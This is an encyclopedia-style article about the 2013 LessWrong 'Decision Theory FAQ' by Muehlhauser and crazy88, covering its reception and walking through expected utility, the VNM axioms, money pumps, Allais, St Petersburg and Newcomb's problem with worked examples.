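# The LessWrong "Decision Theory FAQ" (2013) by Luke Muehlhauser and crazy88

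## What the FAQ is, who has used it, and the terms it teaches

The *Decision Theory FAQ* (2013), by Luke Muehlhauser (username "lukeprog") and the pseudonymous "crazy88", is a long introduction to normative decision theory in eleven questions and answers. It appeared on LessWrong, a web forum about human reasoning and artificial intelligence. Decision theory studies how to choose when the result depends partly on facts the chooser does not know. Its normative branch concerns what an ideally rational agent would choose, rather than what people actually choose.

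LessWrong's archive (2013) dates the post to 28 February 2013 and lists a reading time of 58 minutes. The header dates the last update to 27 March 2013. Muehlhauser was then Executive Director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a donor-funded group working on the safety of advanced AI, and his *Greetings from the Executive Director* (2013) appeared in its newsletter that July. His position is relevant to who used the FAQ because MIRI was among those who recommended it.

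While the FAQ was still in draft, Muehlhauser posted one section, *Decision theory and "winning"*, for comment. In the comments, crazy88 explained that the FAQ was meant to introduce the area, not to make a substantial original contribution. The section was included because crazy88 hoped the FAQ would also be useful to people studying decision theory at universities. The rest of the FAQ mostly assumes that a good theory makes its followers "win", but many academic decision theorists defend a theory whose followers end up with less money in a famous case. For that reason, crazy88 wanted students to see the position as its defenders understand it.

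lukeprog and crazy88 set normative theory, which describes a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power, beside two neighbours. Descriptive theory records how people choose, and prescriptive theory looks for ways to bring them nearer the ideal. The sunk-cost fallacy shows how the work divides: people let past spending sway them when only future benefits should count, psychologists document the habit, and a little training in microeconomics makes it rarer. The FAQ keeps to the normative part. It also leaves out game theory, where several agents choose in response to one another, and social choice theory, which combines many people's preferences into one decision.

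The questions run in this order:

1. What decision theory is.
2. Whether the rational decision is always the right one.
3. How to lay out a decision problem.
4. How to measure an agent's preferences, which brings in utility.
5. What "risk", "ignorance" and "uncertainty" mean as technical terms.
6. How to choose under ignorance, with no probabilities to go on.
7. Whether one can turn ignorance into uncertainty by assigning probabilities anyway.
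8. How to choose under uncertainty, with the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (VNM) and the best-known paradoxes.
9. Whether theories built on such axioms can guide anyone's action.
10. What probability theory contributes.
11. What to make of Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has already acted on a forecast of the agent's choice.

The eleventh answer compares evidential decision theory (EDT), which weighs outcomes by their probability given that the agent performs the act, with causal decision theory (CDT), which weighs them by what the act would bring about. It then covers timeless decision theory (TDT), in which an agent chooses as if she were determining the output of the computation that produces her decision, and ends with the section on "winning". There is no section on updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009.

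Muehlhauser and crazy88 acknowledge drawing heavily on two textbooks, Michael Resnik's *Choices* (1987) and Martin Peterson's *An Introduction to Decision Theory* (2009). They rely more on Peterson, whose book Muehlhauser had elsewhere recommended over Resnik's. The first ten answers take most of their examples from it, often in long quotations. The eleventh answer doesn't use Peterson. Its prisoner's dilemma comes from Resnik, and the rest comes from philosophical papers and books, LessWrong, and a 2010 paper on TDT by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder. A student can therefore check most of the FAQ against one standard textbook, but not the eleventh answer, which was probably the part that most interested LessWrong's readers.

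### Who recommended it, and for what

It would be natural to take the FAQ for LessWrong's standard introduction to decision theory. The evidence supports something narrower.

The LessWrong Wiki's *Decision theory* page lists the FAQ under "Blog posts", directly below a primer by another user, orthonormal. LessWrong's later *decision theory* page keeps both entries. Neither page ranks the two or describes what each is good for.

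The FAQ is quite different from an earlier primer, *Decision Theories* (orthonormal, 2012), which was posted on 13 March 2012 and can be read in ten minutes. The primer skips the axioms. It explains CDT, shows a CDT agent doing badly in Newcomb's problem and in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, and gives one sentence each to TDT, UDT and a variant of UDT called ambient decision theory. In the top comment, the blogger Scott Alexander asked for the advanced theories to be explained as clearly as the basics, and orthonormal agreed that no existing post did this for non-technical readers.

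Another commenter, Sniffnoy, had a more serious complaint. The primer distinguished the theories by how they treat other agents, but EDT and CDT disagree even about a lone smoker whose smoking is a symptom of a lesion that also causes cancer. The FAQ avoids this mistake by distinguishing EDT from CDT by the kind of probability each one uses. It also says far more about TDT than orthonormal's primer does, but it has one sentence less on UDT, even though the FAQ takes an hour to read and the primer takes ten minutes.

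The most specific recommendation of the FAQ is in a guide that MIRI published in November 2014 for people who wanted to join its research. MIRI suggested either Peterson's textbook or the FAQ for learning normative decision theory "in broad strokes". For the VNM theorem it recommended the Wikipedia article or, failing that, the original book, although the FAQ covers the theorem in its eighth answer. It listed Daniel Hintze's *Problem Class Dominance in Predictive Dilemmas* (April 2014) for a comparison of CDT, EDT, TDT and UDT, and Dai's original post for UDT itself. MIRI therefore used the FAQ only for orientation, even though it had every reason to think well of it.

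A short explainer on the main classes of decision theory, written for newcomers to AI safety, lists the FAQ first under further reading. It links to the eleventh answer, which comes after all the groundwork for which MIRI had recommended the FAQ. Newcomers who follow the link won't find two of the theories the explainer covers, UDT and functional decision theory. Functional decision theory is a later proposal by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that treats a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function.

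A list below the FAQ shows 25 posts and comments that link to it. Eleven are from 2013 and six from the next two years. None are from 2021 to 2025, but two posts from February and March 2026, with nearly the same title, discuss how hard it is to align AI with human intentions. Some people therefore still link to the FAQ, but links are weak evidence that anyone learned from it or sent a beginner to it. One link is from MIRI's July 2013 appeal for donations, and MIRI had reasons besides the FAQ's usefulness to link to its director's work. MIRI (2013) also said in that appeal that it maintained LessWrong and that its salaried staff wrote much of the forum's core content, which makes the early links look less like independent evidence.

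Readers' comments are better evidence of use. One reader was "using this as an introduction to decision theory" and stumbled on a "minimax" where the FAQ had previously used "maximin"; the error is still there. Others noticed that the table for the prisoner's dilemma gave 20 years in jail where the quoted story had 25, and that one worked example gave the wrong option the higher expected utility. Both errors have since been corrected. These readers were plainly going through the text line by line. The total of 487 comments overstates this kind of use, because one long thread is a dispute between Yudkowsky and David Pearce over whether a fully rational agent could care only about making paperclips.

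Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*, which concentrates on the timeless and updateless family, has no entry for the FAQ or for orthonormal's primer and mentions them only among the things still to add. This is weak evidence against the FAQ being a usual starting point, because the timeline mostly records new theories and problems, and the FAQ was never meant to supply any. On balance, the FAQ looks like one of two usual starting points on LessWrong, and the fuller one for the academic basics.

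### The fire-insurance case

For those basics lukeprog and crazy88 borrow a problem from Peterson. Insurance on a house worth $100,000 costs $100. Is it worth buying?

The usual way to set the problem out is to break it into states, acts and outcomes. A state is how the world is, in some respect that affects which act the agent would prefer: here, fire or no fire. An act is something she can do, and an outcome is what results from act and state together. Formally, an act is a function that takes a state and returns an outcome. Give "buy the policy" the state "fire" and it returns "house lost, $99,900 in hand", the payout less the premium. The acts must be alternatives, so that she performs exactly one of them, and they are particular acts, such as sailing west in 1492, as opposed to sailing in general. A decision matrix puts the acts in rows and the states in columns:

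| | No fire | Fire |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the policy | House kept, $100 spent | House lost, $99,900 in hand |
| Go without | House kept, nothing spent | House lost, nothing in hand |

The two columns are already a simplification. An owner worried about small kitchen fires would want a third.

Neither row is better in both columns, so the table alone does not settle the matter. The FAQ leaves the question there, with no probability and no answer, but the tools in its later answers are enough to finish the job. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Let *p* be the chance of fire, count the house at its price, and suppose that every dollar is worth the same to the owner (her utility is then "linear in money"):

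- Insurance: *p* × 99,900 + (1 − *p*) × 99,900 = 99,900
- No insurance: *p* × 0 + (1 − *p*) × 100,000 = 100,000 − 100,000*p*

Buying insurance has the higher expected value when 100,000*p* is more than 100, that is, when the chance of fire exceeds 0.1%. At 0.2%, the expected values are 99,900 with insurance and 99,800 without. At 0.05%, they are 99,900 and 99,950, so she should keep her $100.

This calculation does not quite fit the owner in the FAQ. It rates keeping the house and being $100 down as equal to losing the house and holding $99,900, but she prefers the first, so she must value the house above its price. The threshold stays the same, because whatever the house is worth to her, that value appears in the no-fire column of both rows and cancels out, leaving only the payout to weigh against the premium.

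The calculation also uses the same *p* in both rows. This is reasonable only if buying a policy neither makes a fire more likely nor is evidence of how likely one is. If insured people grow careless with candles, the owner needs a separate probability for each act. EDT and CDT differ on which probability to use when an act is evidence of a state but does not cause it.

Because the owner can put a number on *p*, the FAQ calls her choice a "decision under uncertainty". Peterson calls it a decision under risk, and uses "uncertainty" either as a synonym for ignorance or to cover both risk and ignorance. Muehlhauser and crazy88 quote his definitions but use their own, keeping "risk" for discussions of utility. Readers who move on from the FAQ to Peterson's textbook, as MIRI's guide suggests, have to relearn what "uncertainty" means.

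The FAQ also distinguishes rational decisions from right ones. A rational decision is the one the agent has most reason to make at the time, while a right decision, in wording taken from Peterson, is one whose actual outcome is at least as good as every other possible outcome. The FAQ illustrates the difference with another of Peterson's examples. In 1700, King Carl of Sweden attacked a Russian army about ten times the size of his own force of 8,000 and won because a blizzard blinded the Russians. His decision was right but irrational, since the Swedes had no good reason to expect victory.

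Taken literally, that last definition is too strict. Suppose the owner insures and the house burns down. Insuring was her best option, but she would have preferred another possible outcome, in which she kept the house and spent nothing. No choice of hers could therefore have been right once the fire broke out. The definition should instead compare her outcome with what her other acts would have produced in the state that actually came about. With that change, the distinction between rational and right decisions works well. An owner who insures against a 1% chance of fire and never has one made a rational decision that turned out to be wrong, because it cost her $100. If her neighbour faced the same odds, didn't insure and had no fire either, the neighbour's decision was irrational but turned out to be right.

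The assumption that every dollar is worth the same remains doubtful. To show why money is a poor measure of preference, lukeprog and crazy88 offer a choice between $1 million for certain and a 50% chance of $3 million. The gamble has the higher expected monetary value, $1.5 million, but many people would still take the sure million. A utility function can represent their preference. If having nothing has a utility of 0, $1 million has 1,000 and $3 million has 1,500, the second and third millions together add half as much utility as the first. The sure million then has an expected utility of 1,000, and the gamble only 750.

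The same curvature changes the answer about the house. Suppose the owner also has $10,000 in savings, and her utility is the square root of her total wealth. With insurance she has $109,900 whether or not there is a fire, which gives her a utility of about 331.51. Without it she has $110,000 (331.66) if there is no fire and $10,000 (100) if there is. Insurance now raises her expected utility once the chance of fire passes roughly 0.065%, though it raises her expected wealth only above 0.1%. At 0.08%, the policy is worth its $100 price to her even though the insurer expects to pay out $80.

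## Building a utility function and testing the case for expected utility

Without a number for the chance of fire, the house owner would have faced what lukeprog and crazy88 call a decision under ignorance. One rule for such cases, maximin, is to pick the act whose worst outcome is best. Maximax looks only at the best outcomes. The optimism-pessimism rule mixes the two: the agent picks a number between 0 and 1 for her optimism, multiplies each act's best outcome by it, multiplies the worst outcome by the remainder, and adds. The FAQ's example, which comes from Peterson, has two acts and six states, with one row here for each state:

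| State | *a1* | *a2* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 50 |
| 2 | 18 | 87 |
| 3 | 28 | 55 |
| 4 | 10 | 90 |
| 5 | 36 | 75 |
| 6 | 100 | 70 |

Maximin favours *a2*, whose worst outcome is 50, compared with 10 for *a1*. An agent with an optimism of 0.85 prefers *a1*, which she scores at 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × 10 = 86.5, while *a2* gets 0.85 × 90 + 0.15 × 50 = 84. At an optimism of 0.8, both acts score 82.

This choice of *a1* is unappealing. The other act does better in four of the six states and averages 71 against 41, but the rule uses only each act's best and worst outcomes. The FAQ makes the objection with a smaller table, in which one act yields 1, 2 or 100 and the other yields 1, 99 or 100. The rule rates them equal at every degree of optimism, although the second act dominates the first.

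Maximin can also recommend a poor choice. Given a choice between a sure $1.01 and an act that pays $1 in one state and $10,001.01 in the other, a maximin agent takes the $1.01, giving up a chance to gain another $10,000 in order to avoid losing one cent. lukeprog and crazy88 use this case against leximin, a refinement that compares the second-worst outcomes when the worst ones tie. Here the worst outcomes differ, so both rules make the same choice and the objection applies to plain maximin too. More generally, they object that all these rules discard relevant information. That may suit an agent with limited computing power, but the FAQ is about an ideal agent, which has no such limit.

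She could instead supply the missing probabilities herself. Under the principle of insufficient reason, she gives states equal probability when she has no reason to think one more likely than another, and *a2* then wins easily. But the answer depends on how she lists the states. Peterson imagines a traveller who knows nothing about the weather at her destination. She gives rain a probability of 1/2 if her states are rain and no rain, but 2/3 if they are heavy rain, moderate rain and no rain. Bayesians, for whom a probability is a degree of belief, reply that she always has some prior belief to start from. The dispute is then about how she should choose that prior.

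### The four axioms and the theorem

Once every outcome has a probability, most decision theorists agree that the agent should maximize expected utility. One argument is that doing so leaves the agent better off in the long run. Muehlhauser and crazy88 reject it, partly because nobody faces the same problem infinitely often and partly because a gambler can go broke first. To illustrate going broke, they describe two players with $100 each who bet $1 at a time on a fair coin. The example is poor because every bet has an expected gain of zero, so maximizing expected utility gives neither player a reason to play or to stop.

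A better case is a gambler who repeatedly bets all her money on a fair coin flip, tripling it if she wins and losing it all if she doesn't. If every dollar is worth the same to her, she should keep betting, because each bet raises her expected wealth by half. If she starts with $100, her expected wealth after ten rounds is about $5,767, but the probability that she is broke is 1,023/1,024.

The FAQ therefore rests its case on axioms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's concern lotteries, meaning sets of outcomes with known probabilities. lukeprog and crazy88 state them informally; the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, gives them exactly. An agent "weakly prefers" X to Y when she likes X at least as much as Y. If she also weakly prefers Y to X, she is indifferent, and if not, she strictly prefers X. Write *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z for a lottery that yields X with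 probability *p* and Z otherwise. For all lotteries X, Y and Z:

- Completeness: she weakly prefers X to Y, or Y to X.
- Transitivity: if she weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she weakly prefers X to Z.
- Independence: if she strictly prefers X to Y, she strictly prefers *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z to *p*Y + (1 − *p*)Z, for every *p* strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if she strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, there are probabilities *p* and *q*, strictly between 0 and 1, such that she strictly prefers *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z to Y, and Y to *q*X + (1 − *q*)Z.

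In the FAQ's example of independence, someone who prefers an apple to an orange must also prefer a 55% chance of an apple, with cholera otherwise, to a 55% chance of an orange, with cholera otherwise. Continuity seems harder to accept when death is one of the outcomes. If someone prefers $1 million to nothing, and nothing to dying, then she must accept some small enough chance of death in exchange for a chance to get the $1 million. The FAQ uses a one-in-a-million chance of death as its example.

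The FAQ's version of transitivity covers only strict preference, so it is weaker than Thornley's. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can tell one from three and prefers three. If she cares only about taste, her preferences violate Thornley's version of transitivity but not the FAQ's.

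According to the theorem, an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents her preferences. The function gives each outcome a real number, and she weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. Multiplying all the numbers by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, gives a function that represents the same preferences. We can therefore compare differences in utility, but we can't meaningfully call one outcome "twice as good" as another. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) presents computer-checked proofs of the theorem, but the theorem does not establish that anyone ought to have such preferences. To argue for that, lukeprog and crazy88 rely on the separate premise that a rational agent's preferences obey the axioms.

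Muehlhauser and crazy88 wrongly call the appendix to the 1947 edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* the first axiomatization of decision theory. Frank Ramsey had already sketched one in "Truth and Probability", written in 1926 and published posthumously in 1931. Ramsey's project was also more ambitious, because he derived both utilities and degrees of belief from preferences, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given.

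### From preferences to numbers

lukeprog and crazy88 simply supply the utilities in their example of the sure million, but the agent's preferences are enough to produce them. Fix the ends of the scale arbitrarily, say at 0 for $0 and 1,500 for $3 million. Then ask her what chance of $3 million, with nothing otherwise, would be exactly as good as $1 million for certain. If she answers 2/3, $1 million must have a utility of 2/3 × 1,500 = 1,000. A 50% chance of $3 million falls short of her 2/3, so she refuses it. She would accept a 70% chance, which has an expected utility of 1,050.

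Suppose she also finds $2 million exactly as good as a 13/15 chance of $3 million, which gives $2 million a utility of 1,300. If she follows the axioms, she must then find a sure $1 million exactly as good as a 1,000/1,300 (about 77%) chance of $2 million, even though she hasn't been asked to compare them. If she says 60% instead, no utility function fits her preferences, and she has broken at least one axiom.

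### Money pumps, and an agent who remembers

The usual defence of the axioms is that an agent who violates them can end up worse off by her own standards. To defend transitivity, lukeprog and crazy88 quote Peterson's money pump, in which a reader prefers novel *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. Starting with *z*, she swaps it for *y*, swaps *y* for *x*, and then pays a cent to swap *x* for *z*. Each round leaves her with the same novel and one cent less, so a billion rounds cost her $10 million.

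This pump works only on someone who does not foresee the later offers. Suppose she knows there will be just these three. Once she held *x*, she would pay a cent to get *z*, so swapping *y* for *x* would leave her with *z* and a cent poorer. She prefers *y* to that, so she keeps *y* and pays nothing.

Gustafsson grants the point and builds a pump that works despite foresight. She now starts with *x* and knows that she will get up to three offers, in this order: pay a cent and keep *x*, swap *x* for *y*, or swap *x* for *z*. Accepting any offer ends the game. She would accept *z* if offered it, so refusing *y* would mean ending up with *z*, and she would rather take *y*. Refusing to pay the cent would therefore mean ending up with *y*, and she prefers *x* even at the cost of a cent. So she pays to keep a book that she could have kept for free by refusing all three offers. To avoid paying, she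 would have to plan to refuse a swap that she would prefer to make.

Thornley illustrates a violation of completeness with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. An agent may prefer neither, and still prefer neither when a dollar is added to the egg. If she were indifferent between the egg and the album, she would prefer the egg with the dollar. She therefore has a "preferential gap", which completeness rules out. This is the small-improvement argument, which the FAQ cites without explaining. van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, treat it as one of three related arguments and conclude that none of them necessarily reveals a problem for the possibility of rational choice.

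An agent with a gap in her preferences might be open to a money pump. She could swap the egg for the album, then swap the album and a dollar for the egg, since neither swap goes against a preference. Muehlhauser and crazy88 accept that such a pump is possible if swapping incommensurable goods is rational. They concede in a parenthesis, however, that Mandler (2005), in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*, showed that an agent can avoid the pump by letting her present choices depend on her earlier ones.

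Thornley turns this into a policy of never choosing an option that you strictly disprefer to one you have already turned down. Having given up the egg, the agent will not accept the egg minus a dollar, and keeping the album goes against none of her preferences. Thornley argues that following the policy never goes against the agent's preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming, and she can reason backwards from them.

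Gustafsson's book has a harder pump for completeness. Put in terms of the egg and the album, she holds the egg and knows that she will get these offers in turn, with any acceptance ending the game:

1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album less $1.

She might accept or refuse offer 4. Refusing offer 3 therefore risks leaving her with the album less $1 and cannot get her anything she prefers to the album, so she would accept offer 3. Offer 2 is then effectively a choice between the egg less $2 and the album, and she might choose either. Refusing offer 1 therefore risks leaving her with the egg less $2 and cannot get her anything she prefers to the egg less $1. So she accepts offer 1 and pays the dollar, even though she could have kept the egg for free by refusing all four offers.

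Thornley's policy defeats this pump too. If she has turned down offer 1, she will not accept offer 2, and if she has turned down offer 3, she will not accept offer 4. She ends up with the egg or the album and pays nothing.

In reply to Thornley, Gustafsson argued that the policy is a known form of resolute choice, which means sticking to a plan because one has adopted it. On his view, an option that is no longer available gives the agent no reason to refuse the egg less a dollar now. Wanting to avoid pumps doesn't justify the policy by itself either, since she could also avoid them by completing her preferences. But if both remedies work, the pump doesn't favor completeness over the policy, and the argument for completeness rests entirely on the premise that past options are irrelevant. That premise is easy to grant against someone with cyclic preferences, who can escape a pump only by acting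 against what she prefers at the time. Thornley's agent never does that, so the premise is much harder to grant against her, and the FAQ's concession stands.

Gustafsson's argument against cycles does not need completeness, but the arguments for full transitivity, for independence as the theorem uses it, and for continuity all do. For continuity, Gustafsson's book offers only "almost a money-pump argument". Thornley was arguing against the claim, common in writing on AI safety, that theorems show that any agent who does not maximize expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy. Dominated strategies do not appear in the VNM theorem.

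In 1962, the game theorist Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) opens with this remark, then drops the axiom and represents the agent with a family of utility functions. In the usual version of this approach, she prefers one option to another only when all the functions agree. If one function ranks the egg higher and another ranks the album higher, she has a preference gap between them.

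However, Lederman (2023) shows in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* that if the set of options is rich enough, an agent who gives up completeness must also give up independence or a principle called Negative Dominance. Under that principle, an agent prefers one lottery to another only if she prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second.

lukeprog and crazy88 also mention revealed preference theory, in which every choice reveals a preference or indifference, so that there is no room for gaps. The extra dollar answers this, because an indifferent agent would respond to it and an agent with a gap might not. A single forced choice hides the difference. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes the same complaint about the data used to align AI systems with human values, since the people who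 supply it generally have to state a preference and cannot answer that two options are incomparable.

### The Allais and Ellsberg choices

The best-known case against independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais. The FAQ's version has two choices:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | $24,000 for certain | 33/34 chance of $27,000 |
| Choice 2 | 34% chance of $24,000 | 33% chance of $27,000 |

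Many people choose 1A and 2B. Let *u* be their utility function, with *u*($0) = 0. Preferring 1A to 1B means that *u*($24,000) > 33/34 × *u*($27,000). Multiplying both sides by 0.34 gives 0.34 × *u*($24,000) > 0.33 × *u*($27,000). This means they should prefer 2A to 2B, so no utility function fits both choices.

In the version that crazy88 and lukeprog first posted, option 2A had the wrong prize and the inference from independence was reversed. A reader caught both errors, and they have been corrected. The FAQ still assumes, without saying so, that a 34% chance of playing 1B is the same as a straight 33% chance of $27,000. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists this assumption as a fifth axiom, Reduction.

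The statistician Leonard Savage replied that these preferences are mistaken and that independence is sound. lukeprog and crazy88 report his conclusion but not his reasoning, which is easiest to see with 100 numbered tickets. In choice 2, let tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option. Ticket 1 pays $24,000 under 2A and nothing under 2B, while tickets 2 to 34 pay $24,000 under 2A and $27,000 under 2B. The choice therefore matters only if the ticket is one of the first 34, and in that case it is identical to choice 1. The other 66 tickets are no reason to prefer A in one choice and B in the other. Peterson notes, however, that many people who have thought very hard about the example still keep both preferences.

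Gustafsson's money pump for independence exploits an agent with Allais preferences, who prefers 1A to 1B but 2B to 2A. Suppose she holds 2B as a two-stage gamble, with a 34% chance of reaching the second stage and then a 33/34 chance of $27,000. If she reaches the second stage, someone will offer her a sure $24,000 in place of the gamble. She knows she would accept, because she prefers 1A to 1B, so she effectively holds 2A. Since she prefers 2B, she will pay a cent now to cancel the coming offer. She could refuse it later for free, but then she would have to turn down $24,000 that she would rather take. Thornley's policy does not help her, because it applies only when she prefers neither option. The case against Allais preferences is therefore stronger than the case against gaps.

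Daniel Ellsberg's urn raises the problem of missing probabilities again. It holds 30 yellow balls and 60 that are red or blue in unknown proportions, and a correct bet pays $100. Many people prefer betting on yellow to betting on red, but also prefer "red or blue" to "yellow or blue". The first preference requires a probability of red below 1/3, and the second requires one above 1/3. lukeprog and crazy88 point out that anyone who refuses to turn ignorance into probabilities can easily reply that expected utility does not apply here. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports data in which departures from completeness and transitivity appear together. It cites Mandler's point that such preferences can be coherent, but notes that theorists have not yet fitted them into the usual independence-based models.

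### The St Petersburg game

Expected utility theory also seems to overvalue some gambles. *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the classic case to Nicolaus Bernoulli in 1713. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and if that takes *n* tosses she wins 2^*n*. Each possible *n* adds 2^*n* × 1/2^*n* = 1 to the expected value. Since *n* has no upper limit, the expected value is infinite, and the theory implies that no finite price to play is too high.

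lukeprog and crazy88 state the prize in units of utility, so it is no use replying that extra dollars matter less and less. They acknowledge that the VNM theorem assigns every lottery a real number, which excludes infinite utility. But they think a capped game of Peterson's preserves the problem. Its prize is the smaller of 2^*n* × 10^−100 and some finite limit *L*. Even if *L* is extremely low, they argue, paying that amount to play seems unreasonable, because about nine times out of ten the player wins no more than 8 × 10^−100.

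The arithmetic does not support the FAQ's conclusion about paying 1. If *L* = 1, the prize stays below 1 for every *n* up to 332, and each of those cases adds 10^−100 to the expected utility. Longer runs pay 1, with a combined probability of about 1.1 × 10^−100. The total is about 3.3 × 10^−98, so an agent who maximizes expected utility would refuse to pay 1, just as common sense suggests. A game is always worth less than its top prize unless it pays that prize every time. For the expected utility to reach 1, the limit would have to be roughly 2 to the power of 10^100, which is not "extremely low". The FAQ cites Peterson (2009, p. 85) for the game and the odds but states the conclusion about paying 1 in its own words, so that mistake should not be attributed to the textbook.

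Limiting utility still leaves a milder puzzle. Seven times out of eight the player wins at most 8 × 10^−100, yet according to the theory she should pay up to about 40 times that to play. Some people will still find this too much, but they are disputing how much weight to give small chances of relatively huge prizes, which a limit on utility cannot settle.

### Guidance and goals

Even if the axioms are sound, a VNM agent must state her preferences between lotteries before anyone can work out her utilities, so she already knows which lottery she prefers. lukeprog and crazy88 take this objection seriously. Following Peterson, they distinguish an indirect approach, which derives utilities from preferences between risky acts, from a direct approach, which derives those preferences from utilities and probabilities. Peterson's example is a forty-year-old woman deciding whether to divorce her husband.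 On the indirect approach, she should make her preferences consistent and then do as she likes, while on the direct approach she should assign numbers to her desires and beliefs and calculate the expected utility of each option. The FAQ concludes that only the direct approach seems to offer guidance, though that approach was very new at the time.

That concedes too much, because people can start from easy comparisons and calculate hard ones. The agent who answered 2/3 and 13/15 had not considered gambles on $2 million against a sure $1 million, but she could work out from her answers that she should require a 77% chance of the $2 million before giving up the $1 million. Completeness does require her to have this preference already, but on Gustafsson's reading she only needs to be disposed to rank the two options if she compared them. The objection is stronger when stated preferences conflict,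 because someone with Allais preferences learns that she must give one up, but not which. The direct approach also has a gap, since its defenders still have to explain why an agent should multiply utilities by probabilities and add the results, which is the question the axioms were meant to answer.

The philosopher David Pearce raised a different objection in the comments. The FAQ illustrates maximin with Jane, who orders a hamburger because she does not know whether the chef can cook monkfish. Pearce called her choice irrational because she had discounted the cow's much stronger preference not to be harmed. He held that rationality requires impartially weighing every being's perspective, and that putting a weak preference above a strong one is arbitrary. Yudkowsky answered that instrumental rationality takes a utility function as given and finds the actions with the highest expected utility.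 An agent that cared only about paperclips could fully understand happiness and still make paperclips. Requiring altruism would narrow the range of agents under discussion without changing how they reason.

Yudkowsky's answer correctly describes the FAQ's theory. The axioms constrain how Jane's preferences relate to one another, and she can satisfy them whether or not she cares about the cow. They also give no meaning to Pearce's comparison between the strength of her preference and the cow's, because each agent's utility scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit. Pearce would need some other measure to show that the cow's preference is stronger.

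But the view that rationality fixes no goals is awkward for Gustafsson's defence of the axioms, which is the most thorough one. Some agents could avoid money pumps because they value sticking to their plans for its own sake. Gustafsson has to argue that this preference is irrational, and accepts that doing so goes beyond a purely formal theory. His argument restricts what a rational agent may want, though far less than Pearce's impartiality does.

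## Choosing between causal and evidential decision theory

In the fire-insurance case the owner could use one chance of fire for both acts. Once an act is evidence of something it does not cause, "maximize expected utility" is an incomplete instruction. lukeprog and crazy88 write the expected utility of an act *A* as a sum over its possible outcomes *O*:

EU(*A*) = Σ P_*A*(*O*) × V(*A* & *O*)

V(*A* & *O*) is the value to the agent of doing *A* and getting *O*. P_*A*(*O*) is the probability of *O* on the supposition that she does *A*, and there are two ways to suppose it:

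- EDT uses the conditional probability P(*O* | *A*), which is how likely *O* is given the news that she does *A*.
- CDT uses the probability of a counterfactual: if she were to do *A*, *O* would result.

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the difference between CDT and EDT with an example from the Second World War. If Germany had built nuclear weapons in 1944, Hitler would probably have used them. But if we learned that Germany actually had them, we would conclude that something, perhaps sabotage, had prevented their use. CDT uses the first kind of supposition, and EDT uses the second.

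Philosophers have formulated causal decision theory in several ways, which agree only under certain background assumptions. Evidential decision theory (EDT) has the advantage here because it relies on conditional probability, which is much better understood than causation.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard test case. In the FAQ's version, a superintelligent machine called Omega presents a player with two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000, and box B is opaque. The player can take only B or take both. Omega has already put $1 million in B if it predicted that she would take only B, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both. Omega has predicted correctly in all thousand of its previous games, and it leaves before the player chooses.

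| | Box B full | Box B empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take B only ("one-box") | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both ("two-box") | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing dominates, but everyone who has tried it has gone home with $1,000.

lukeprog and crazy88 work the case with a perfect predictor and a player whose utility is linear in money. For an EDT agent, one-boxing makes it certain that B is full and two-boxing makes it certain that B is empty, so she compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and one-boxes. A CDT agent knows that her choice cannot change what is in B, so she uses the same probability in both rows. At even odds she compares $500,000 with $501,000 and two-boxes. Other odds would change both figures but leave the gap at $1,000.

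If Omega is right with probability *a* whichever way the agent chooses, an EDT agent one-boxes whenever *a* is above 50.05%. The expected value of one-boxing is 1,000,000*a* dollars, and that of two-boxing is 1,001,000(1 − *a*) + 1,000*a* dollars, so one-boxing is better when 2,000,000*a* > 1,001,000. At 51% accuracy, one-boxing is worth $510,000 and two-boxing $491,000. Someone who one-boxes only because Omega seems infallible is therefore not following EDT.

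One reader of the FAQ asked about a player who decides by flipping a fair coin. Omega could be right about her only half the time, so the reader suspected that the problem was inconsistent. Another commenter, wedrifid, answered that the problem needs a clause on randomizing, which the FAQ's version lacks. According to *Newcomb's Problem*, an entry on the explainer website Arbital, Newcomb's original version had such a clause, under which Omega leaves B empty for anyone who tries to decide by coin. The player then gets $500 on average, less than she would get by simply taking both boxes. Arbital suggests that we can instead suppose Omega can predict the coin. She then averages $500,500, about half of what a committed one-boxer gets. Either clause removes the inconsistency, and neither gives an EDT or a CDT agent a reason to flip.

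The FAQ's only argument for two-boxing is the argument from dominance. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has a more vivid one. A friend who has seen inside B and wants the player to get as much money as possible will advise taking both boxes, whether B is empty or full. The player knows this before the friend speaks, so it's odd for her to take only B.

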